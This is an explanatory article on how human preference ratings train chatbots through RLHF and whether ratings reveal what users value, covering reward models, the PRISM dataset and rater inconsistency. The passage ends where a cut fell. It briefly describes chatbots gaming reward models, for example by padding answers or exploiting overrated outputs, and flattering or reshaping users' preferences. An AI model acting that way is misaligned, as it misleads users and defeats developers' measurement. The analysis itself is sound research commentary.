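# Human preference ratings and other evidence of what users value in training AI

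## How preference ratings train a model and what they are compared with

A preference rating is a person's score for an AI system's answer, or their choice between two or more answers, collected by a developer to train or evaluate the system. Raters may be paid workers or ordinary users. Developers use ratings to make chatbots give answers that people like better. Developers and researchers also treat ratings as evidence of what users value, though this interpretation is open to question. Researchers can also learn what people value by asking them directly, watching how they use a product, following up a month later, or bringing a group together to discuss it.

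### From a click to a changed model

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. This training alone does not make it follow instructions, and nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses people's judgments of answers to train the chatbot. A second model, the reward model, learns from preference ratings to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The chatbot then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

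Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that became the standard reference. The team, at OpenAI, used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote sample answers, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt (the user's request). Each ranking therefore gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model's dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

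Some products collect ratings by showing two answers and asking which is better, while others offer only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. An early Anthropic interface used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Much of this detail is lost before training. Lambert notes that Anthropic's eight-point ratings were reduced to a record of which answer the rater preferred. The preferred answer may not be good, since it only had to be better than the alternatives shown.

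To turn such records into scores, most reward models use a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a score r, and

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the gap matters: adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the subject, derives the training loss from this formula. For each comparison it is

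loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and training adjusts the reward model to make the loss smaller.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord. Answer A is a short letter, ready to send, and answer B is a longer explanation of the law. The reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts a σ(0.8) = 69% chance that a rater will prefer A. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.17 and training narrows the gap, with a correction more than twice as strong because the prediction was further off.

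If 100 raters compare the same two answers and 69 pick A, the total loss is smallest when the gap in scores equals log(69/31), which is again 0.8. The gap therefore reflects how the raters divided, but not how much any of them cared. A 50–50 split produces a gap of zero whether all the raters were indifferent or half felt strongly each way. Meta, the developer of the Llama models, added a term for strength of preference when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation", which seems fair.

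In the last stage the chatbot writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards whatever scored well. No person needs to read these answers. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

training score = r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer).

If the chatbot becomes 20 times as likely as before to write the letter that scored 1.2, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, and the training score falls to 0.9. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate fitted to ratings. If training pushes hard enough towards the highest scores, the chatbot will produce answers that the reward model overrates.

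The procedure worked well when judged by preference ratings, the same kind of evidence used to train the model. Contractors preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even the answers of a trained model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to GPT-3's. Other contractors, who had supplied none of the training data, favoured the trained models at about the same rate. This is good evidence that RLHF gives raters more of what they rate highly. But Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and they made no claim about human values at large.

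### What the method takes for granted

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out three assumptions behind this use of ratings: that the rater has a preference about the answer, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling ratings recovers a common signal when raters disagree.

The tenant's question shows how each could fail. A paid worker with no interest in deposits still has to click on something, and the click may be a non-attitude, an answer from someone with no opinion on the question. Or the worker may form a preference while answering, based on whatever stands out on the screen, such as layout. Psychologists call this a constructed preference.

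Rating can go wrong even when the rater has a settled view. OpenAI's contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Their instructions also changed. They were told to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A conscientious contractor could therefore score the same answer differently in the two phases without changing their mind about it.

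When ratings are pooled, a 69–31 split might come from random error around one shared view, or from two groups of tenants, one that wants a letter and one that wants to understand its rights. The fitted scores are the same in both cases. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert makes the broader complaint that a single number has to reflect honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the rater's culture and the design of the screen.

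Ghafouri and colleagues expect the assumptions behind preference ratings to hold reasonably well where one answer is plainly better, where raters agree on what they are judging and where they already have stable views. They have more doubts about ratings of political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice. They also found some raters inconsistent enough to change majority verdicts.

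In measurement theory, reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result under equivalent conditions, and validity is how well it captures what it is meant to capture, which here is what people value. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give the same scores each time, but those scores won't be valid if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

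The contractors who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen from each pair at random. This agreement rate does not show whether any one contractor would make the same choice next week. It also does not establish validity, since people who work from the same instructions can agree on something that users do not want.

It also matters whether the measure is meant to capture preferences, values or wellbeing. A person has a preference when they favour one option over another in a particular situation. A value is a more general and lasting standard, such as honesty or independence, by which a person can judge their own preferences. Wellbeing is how well the person's life is going. These can conflict. The tenant, for example, might prefer a flattering answer, value honesty, and be worse off in a month for having followed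 the advice. Much of the technical literature does not distinguish preferences from values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them.

### Other evidence, and how to judge it

Researchers could also collect other evidence of what the tenant values. Stated priorities are what she says matters to her in AI answers in general, such as accuracy above friendliness. Feedback from everyday use includes a thumbs-up, a rephrased question or a decision to stop using the product. She gives a hindsight rating after she has sent the letter and seen what the landlord did. A wellbeing measure is a validated questionnaire on mood, loneliness, mental health or life satisfaction, which she fills in repeatedly. In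 an interview, a researcher asks what she hoped to get from the advice and why it mattered to her. A deliberative panel gathers the views of a group, usually chosen to represent a population, rather than hers alone. The group studies and discusses an issue, such as how far a chatbot should take a tenant's side, before giving its views.

All of these kinds of evidence can be tested for repeatability and validity. When they are used for training, they also need to be tested for resistance to gaming. RLHF optimises for high scores, so it will amplify a small bias that would only be a nuisance in an ordinary survey. If raters slightly prefer long answers, for example, the chatbot can raise its score by padding.

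The remaining, practical tests are coverage, cost and speed. Coverage concerns which people, languages and subjects the evidence represents; the data that Ouyang and colleagues used were more than 96% English. Speed matters more than one might expect, because the model keeps changing during training and ratings are most useful when they concern answers from the current model or a similar one. A rater can compare two answers immediately, and a reward model can then score any number of new ones. A wellbeing questionnaire may come much closer to measuring what matters, but it takes weeks and gives the developer no direct way to tell which of several hundred answers made the difference.

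### The PRISM dataset

Ratings are easier to compare with other evidence when the same people supply both. PRISM is a public dataset built for this purpose. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

Before talking to any model, participants used a slider to show how far they agreed that it is important for an AI model to be factual, helpful, well written, safe, creative and so on. They then held up to about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something connected with their values and two on a controversial subject. Participants wrote the opening message themselves. Up to four models from a pool of 21 replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".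 The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The model with the highest score continued the conversation. Afterwards, participants rated the highest-scoring reply on seven of the original attributes and reported how much each had mattered in their choice.

Some of the 1,500 people did not reach the rating stage. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,396 participants living in 35 countries, who had rated 29,347 opening replies in 7,978 conversations. In the median conversation, the highest-rated reply scored 52 points above the lowest-rated one.

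PRISM's raters resembled real users more than OpenAI's contractors did, since they asked their own questions and had no guidelines on what makes a reply good. But its participants skew White, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, partly to keep length from influencing the scores, and by design most of the conversations were about values or controversies. The dataset is therefore a better guide to short exchanges of opinion than to a long programming session with a 2026 model. A follow-up, *PRISM-X* (2026), addresses longer-term questions and brought back 530 of the original participants.

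In the dataset's representative US sample, the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time. A developer that trained one chatbot on the pooled ratings would leave many of these people without their favourite.

### Human ratings in 2026

Developers now use other sources of reward alongside human ratings. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer against a known solution, and the result serves as the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers still have choices to make, since they may also want to reward style or brevity. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes checkable rewards as dependable but limited to outcomes a computer can verify, and preference-based reward models as usable almost anywhere but hard to inspect.

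*JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant sources for requests with no checkable answer. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or, more often in training, another language model uses to score an answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) expresses the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. For the tenant's letter, a rubric might give three points for citing the right law, two for setting a deadline and one for a civil tone. A letter that cites the right law in a civil tone but sets no deadline would earn four out of six. In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater and compares whole answers, sometimes under a written set of principles, or constitution.

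The amount of human rating that goes into current chatbots is not public, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Developers still collect human ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's paid workers. Anthropic (2026) says it trained the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 towards the values in its constitution, on data that may include user feedback. The trade in ratings for evaluation is also growing. Lambert reports that Arena, which ranks models by people's choices between pairs of answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of offering such comparisons to businesses.

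Training with rubrics or constitutions still requires knowing what users value, because somebody has to choose the criteria and set the weights. For the tenant's rubric, somebody has to decide whether a civil tone deserves one point or three.

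## Whether preferences can stand in for values

A developer who cannot decide how many points a civil tone deserves could set the weights to match which letters people choose. This assumes that choices show what people care about, which economists have argued over since the 1930s. Much of that argument also applies to ratings of chatbots.

### The case for trusting choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, an approach known as revealed preference theory. Under this definition, someone prefers tea to coffee if she takes tea when she could have either, and an economist needs no theory of what goes on in her head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposal was highly influential, but most economists did not follow Samuelson in doing away with mental states. The more common view now is that a preference is a ranking in a person's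 mind and that choices are evidence of it.

The approach still has two attractions. Anyone can observe a choice, and inferring preferences from choices avoids paternalism, which means deciding for people what is good for them. Thoma (2020) credits it with "epistemic humility" about other people's interests. A company that trains on ratings can say it gave users what they picked, rather than deciding for them that they ought to want, for example, blunt answers.

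A choice doesn't necessarily reveal the reason for it. *Private and Public Preferences* gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. Trivially, he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government at all. He may just think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Similarly, a paid rater who clicks on answer A would rather click on A than on B, but perhaps because A looks like what the instructions ask for.

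Philosophers still disagree about whether revealed preference theory survives such cases. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds its longevity surprising given the criticism it has faced. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, defends it but concedes that economists need some account of how the chooser sees the options. This concession matters a great deal for ratings, because a rater may mistakenly think she is choosing the accurate answer.

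RLHF uses a softened version of the theory that allows for mistakes. In the standard model of "noisily rational" choice, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise, the chance of choosing an option rises with its value U to the person. For two options it comes to

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (U(A) − U(B))).

If β is zero, people choose at random. When β is large, they almost always pick the option they value more. Setting β to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry formula. In this model, mistakes are random noise, which averages out over enough ratings. But if raters share a habit, such as trusting confident prose, they make mistakes in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove them. The fitted scores then include the habit as though it were something people value.

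Behavioural economists have found many such habits, as well as choices that change with how a question is asked. Economists have not agreed on how to judge what is good for people when their choices conflict. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly (2016)* calls the attempts so far a "hodgepodge".

### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that knowing exactly what a person would do in every possible situation would not be enough to work out what the person wants.

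They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, records how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, habits and mistakes. Behaviour, π, is the result:

p(R) = π.

The researcher observes behaviour π and has to recover the reward function R. But for any π and R, some planner maps R to π, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π.

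Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, the usual scientific way to rule out absurd ones, does not rule out such a planner. Among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour are that she wants nothing and just acts this way, that she wants exactly what she does, and that she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. Every explanation also has an opposite. Define −p as the planner that does with any R what p would do with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so a person with both her values and her reasoning reversed would behave identically and take hardly any more words to describe. A realistic explanation has to include the person's particular biases, so it is probably much longer than the absurd ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this rather than prove it.

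Ratings raise a more ordinary version of the problem. The tenant has drafted her own letter to the landlord and asks a chatbot whether it is any good. Answer A is polished and calls the letter excellent. Answer B is clumsily written but points out that the letter relies on a law that doesn't apply. She picks A. She may value flattery, or she may value the truth and mistake fluency for accuracy.

If 69 out of 100 such raters pick A, the gap in scores is 0.8, as before. Here are two ways to get it:

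- **Raters value flattery.** Praise is worth 0.8 more to them than accuracy, and they make no systematic mistake.
- **Raters value truth but fluency sways them.** Accuracy is worth 1.0, which favours B, but polish makes A seem better by 1.8. The difference is again 0.8.

Both explanations predict that 69% of raters will pick A, so a million more ratings of the same pair would not favour either. Ratings of a different pair would distinguish them. Suppose answer C is accurate and polished, while D is flattering and clumsy. If raters value flattery, 69% should pick D. If they value truth but fluency sways them, C has both advantages, so the gap is 2.8 and 94% should pick C.

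Suppose 94% do pick C. This is good evidence against flattery, but it doesn't prove that raters are making a mistake when polished writing sways them. They might care more about good prose than about being right. To rule this out, a researcher has to make an assumption about people, such as that nobody who wants her deposit back would trade correct legal advice for style. Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour "normative assumptions". Observation alone cannot supply them. They point out that people constantly make such assumptions about one another, and often agree.

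Their own example is a poker game. Alice stays in the hand against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. The two motives are exact opposites and produce the same move. One could find out more by watching her in a hand where she knew Bob's cards. The equivalent for the tenant is to tell her which answer is accurate and ask again. Each way of breaking the tie brings an assumption with it:

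| Extra evidence | Result that suggests fluency swayed her | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her which answer is accurate and let her choose again | She switches to B | Choices made with the facts count for more |
| Give her more time | She switches to B | Slower judgments are closer to her values |
| Ask why she picked A | She thought it was correct | She knows her reasons and reports them honestly |
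| Ask again after the landlord replies | She wishes she had picked B | Her later judgment outranks her earlier one |

These assumptions seem reasonable for legal advice but are less reliable for a poem, where a reader's quick reaction may reflect what they care about better than a slow one.

Raters' preferences can also reflect their beliefs about what the system can do, as well as their values. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, while a rater with the same values who expects the car to make mistakes will prefer the long one. In an experiment, the researchers changed the preferences participants gave by changing their beliefs about what the system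 could do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest narrowing the possible explanations by assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, known as resource rationality. A rater with one minute cannot look up a statute, so she relies on how competent the writing sounds. This makes the fluency explanation more plausible than one in which she wants to be misled. Resource rationality is still a normative assumption, but a modest one, and psychologists can test its predictions.

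Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning values from behaviour alone. It doesn't make ratings useless, because developers can usually also ask people questions and check facts. Developers still have to decide which of a person's conflicting responses to believe.

### When people consume more than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

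Their model gives each user two decision-makers. "System 2" thinks ahead, and "system 1" impulsively reaches for the next item. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. A user looks through a series of posts or videos. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v on average, and the time spent on it could have earned W elsewhere. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it has lost interest the user ought to leave, but after each item system 1 carries on anyway with probability p, which they call "moreishness". On average,

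items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second covers the items consumed on impulse, each of which wastes W. If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 keeps the user off the platform.

Take v = 1.6 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items wanted | Items consumed | Net benefit |
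|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4.8 |

A platform that measures only how much people consume cannot tell very moreish content from content that stays interesting for longer. In one example, users consume eight items of either kind, but their benefit is zero from the moreish content and 4.8 from the other. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, consumption peaks at the point where the user's benefit reaches zero. If moreishness increases further, the user quits, so the platform would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

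The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it misreads what they do, so removing the profit motive would not fix the problem. Consumption can mislead even without impulsiveness. For example, a user may sit through a long series of instructional videos because nobody offered a short one. In the model, consumption is still a good guide when nothing is very moreish and all the content is about equally valuable.

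Kleinberg and colleagues recommend surveying a sample of users to see whether longer sessions are associated with greater satisfaction. A platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay. In the very moreish case, users wanted five items and consumed eight. Eliminating unwanted use would be a poor goal in itself, because a platform with no users would meet it.

The model is theoretical, so it cannot measure how often any of this happens. It also describes feeds of posts and videos, whose engagement data differ from ratings because a rater at least stops to compare two answers. But the rater may spend only seconds on the comparison, and could choose an answer that appeals to system 1 but that system 2 would reject.

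### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further. They argue that AI should not aim at people's preferences even if developers could measure them perfectly.

One reason preferences may not be able to stand in for values is that a preference is only a ranking, without the reasons behind it. Suppose a tenant prefers the shorter of two letters. She might be in a hurry, like its polite tone, or struggle with legal English. If the shorter letter is rude next time, she would probably still choose it if she were in a hurry, but not if she cared most about tone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the rankings is likely to generalise badly.

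Some values are also hard to place on one scale. A person may have to choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom. She may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent, because a small improvement to one option wouldn't decide her choice. A reward model can't represent this because it has to give each option a number.

Raters also tend to judge something narrower than what developers need to know, usually how well an answer follows the instructions or how harmless it is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, which differ from judgments of what is best overall or best for the user. They imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Most might say yes without considering whether such a model ought to exist.

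Preferences change, and AI can change them. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* argues that people form preferences partly through interacting with AI. If satisfying expressed preferences is the only test, a chatbot that respects its users scores no better than one that teaches them to want what it provides. A user whose chatbot has praised her for a year may come to expect praise and give higher ratings to responses that include it.

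Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align AI with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. They think RLHF already works roughly this way, because raters apply criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and their ratings are data about those criteria. They also accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning travel or solving mathematics homework, where people can readily trade one consideration against another. They mainly object to using such scores for a general assistant that advises someone over many years.

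The proposal leaves a hard problem, because people disagree about what a good assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on standards more easily than on how to rank every outcome. That seems likely for a minimum standard, such as not making up laws that don't exist, but it is less clear for how far to comfort someone who has made a mistake.

### What people would want if they knew more

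AI could aim at what people would prefer if they had the relevant facts and reasoned well. Philosophers developed versions of this older idea in the 1950s, and economists use it to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. *Behavioral Welfare Economics (2020)* argues for a working presumption in favour of judgments that are informed and free of behavioural bias.

The informed-preference view also distinguishes paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. If the chatbot corrects the law in the tenant's letter, it interferes only with her means, because she wants her deposit back and the letter as written won't get it. If the chatbot decides that she shouldn't want reassurance, it interferes with her ends. The view easily justifies correcting the letter but gives little support to interfering with her ends.

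*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose true preferences would appear if her biases were removed. She may have no such preferences. If the tenant reads a warm answer and a blunt one and favours whichever comes first, there is no neutral reading order that would reveal her real view, and a researcher who reports one anyway has chosen it for her.

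Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, but point out that people sometimes change what they value without learning anything, for example by drifting or by adapting to a bad situation. Neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed, so this approach gives no way to choose between them. It works best when learning a particular fact would change someone's mind.

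### Ratings as evidence

Most of these arguments are against defining value as whatever people choose. They leave open the weaker claim that ratings are useful evidence of what people value, as a fever is evidence of an infection without being the infection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this themselves, and conclude that preferences can serve as "proxies for our values". How good a proxy they are is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a question about law and a request for comfort.

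Defenders of ratings can also point out that every alternative depends on a theory of value. To use a wellbeing measure, a developer must assume that mood or life satisfaction matters most, and decide how much of it to give up for honesty. Using hindsight ratings means favoring the user's later judgment, even though the user may blame good advice for a bad result caused by a stubborn landlord. Stated priorities put general principles above particular choices, deliberative panels put considered views above unconsidered ones, and some interviews start from a rival theory of what a value is. Ratings leave less room for researchers' opinions about how people should live, though some remains, since somebody writes the instructions that define "helpful" for raters.

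This reply is fair, but it shows only that ratings are not alone in depending on theory. It does not justify leaving the theory unstated, as most alignment researchers seem to do. In the review by Smart and colleagues, 79% of papers left values undefined and 90% treated them as measurable, so at least 69% treated values as measurable without defining them. The review also found that 91% of papers did not specify whose values they meant and that 53% treated values as fixed.

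Some of these figures depend on how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. They began with four influential papers on training AI from human feedback, including the one by Ouyang and colleagues, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Papers found this way were likely to use preferences as a stand-in for values, so the fact that most did is weak evidence about alignment research that started elsewhere. The sample also favours well-known papers and contains nothing from the past two years.

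The 90% figure also needs careful interpretation. Smart and colleagues counted values as measurable if researchers could record them as data with "negligible loss of precision". Many researchers collect ratings without holding such a strong view, and readers had to infer the view from the work each paper reported.

Two members of the team read each paper. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the rates they list for 15 individual questions average about 70%. Readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was only 0.22 for that question, compared with 0.54 for whether values are measurable. The 79% is therefore a rough figure, but it would have to be very wrong for most of these papers to have defined what they were measuring.

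## Whether people give the same rating twice

A simple way to test a rating is to ask the same person for it again, but most preference datasets contain no such repeats. When studies do repeat the question, individuals often change their answers, although averages over many people can be very stable.

### Answers from people with no opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that the correlation was low on several issues. He thought many of the answers came from people who had no real opinion. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this work to AI training, add that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically.

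In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that answers are also unstable because many of them express preferences that people construct when asked. In experiments he and Sarah Lichtenstein had run earlier, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. In *Moral preference reversals* (2024), some moral judgments also fully reversed when people rated the options instead of choosing between them.

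A developer should treat these two kinds of answer differently. A constructed preference provides some information about what a person values, while an answer from someone with no opinion provides none, however often the developer asks. If a rater picks answer A in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable. But training goes wrong if her choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which answer came first, because the reward model may learn that too.

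### Similar items in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms*, for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, on a scale from 0 to 100. These people rated users' requests, not a chatbot's answers, and Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline cases.

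To find matches, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In PRISM, they paired prompts that the same person had rated if the lists had a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means identical. Nobody rated the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, so they lowered the threshold to 0.7 there. They counted two scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points.

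By this test, people gave conflicting scores on 136 of 683 matched pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and on 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). One PRISM participant wrote "Hello" on three occasions, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Both percentages need careful interpretation. The PRISM search matched prompts, and the replies were also identical in only 65 of the 136 conflicts. In the rest, someone had given different scores to different replies, as raters are supposed to do. An appendix reports a far higher conflict rate for PRISM at the same threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, probably because of the same problem. PRISM participants scored up to four replies to each opening message, so its about 8,000 conversations contain roughly 40,000 pairs of competing replies to the same prompt.

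The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. One of the researchers judged that three pairs made the same request in different words. The other four differed in ways that ought to affect the score, such as how graphic a story about animal cruelty should be. On the three equivalent pairs, people's two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The 29% is probably the fairest estimate of inconsistency here, though it depends on three pairs and one researcher's view that they are equivalent.

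Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for causes. They narrowed the PRISM conflicts to 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same, and sorted them by hand:

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
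| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political opinion, scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores conflicted, so it does not mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues also assumed part of their result when they sorted the cases. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, and all 18 conflicts over generic messages were classified as non-attitudes. These conflicts could also have arisen because PRISM participants usually scored several replies side by side. Someone might give a plain greeting 100 beside a bizarre reply and 10 beside a charming one. A score that depends so much on the other replies is a poor measure of the greeting, but the participant would still have had a preference each time.

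### Inconsistency and leniency

Inconsistent ratings would do less damage if the errors went equally in both directions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they do not. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each person

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within a theme / expected variance of a random set of that person's scores.

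The half of raters with the lower ratios scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated five-rater panels that labelled each prompt harmful or harmless by majority vote. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the label for 18.6% of prompts.

However, the ratio compares a person's scores for different prompts, which vary in severity by design. Suppose a theme contains a mild, a moderate and a severe request. One rater scores them 10, 50 and 90. Another thinks the whole subject is off limits and scores all three 90. If their scores elsewhere vary by similar amounts, the first rater has the higher ratio and the lower average, and so counts as both inconsistent and lenient. But the first rater may have paid more attention to what each request asked for. The 13-point difference could therefore partly reflect two legitimate ways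 of judging harm.

The 18.6% also looks too high. According to an appendix, 17 labels flipped when the panels contained only the more consistent raters, and 11 flipped when they contained only the less consistent ones. Seventeen of the 150 prompts is 11%, and only the two counts added together, 28, come close to 18.6%. Some labels would also flip by chance, since the majority in a panel of five can easily go either way on a borderline prompt.

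Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. They also found no simple way to identify such raters in advance. Age, education, politics and personality predicted little or nothing about who was inconsistent.

### The same choice three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains a more direct test. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A chatbot had written both answers, one with access to personal details about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

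People who compared the same answers twice preferred the same one both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They chose the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". These people had better reason to hold a preference than most paid raters, since the questions were their own.

Agreement of 68% sounds close to the 50% that coin tosses would produce, but it understates how much information each choice contains. Suppose a person has a stable preference and each choice matches it with probability p. Two choices agree if both match the preference or both miss it, so

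agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

A rater who reverses herself almost a third of the time may be expressing her stable preference four times out of five. If she compares the same two responses twice, and each time has an independent 0.8 chance of choosing the one she prefers, the probability that her choices agree is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

The calculation is approximate. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a change from a preference to a tie counted as a disagreement. With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high 50s to the high 70s. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but it could be chance in so small a sample.

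Inconsistency also limits how accurately any reward model can predict people's choices. The same formula gives p = 0.85 for the strong preferences, so a model that always predicted each person's stable preference would be right about 85% of the time on those choices. The researchers' reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences in the wider study, and some of its errors were probably due to participants' inconsistency.

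### Learning or noise

People can learn what they think by making choices, so a changed answer isn't always a mistake. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish changes that come from learning from those that are mistakes. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. 404 people completed three to five sessions, about two days apart.

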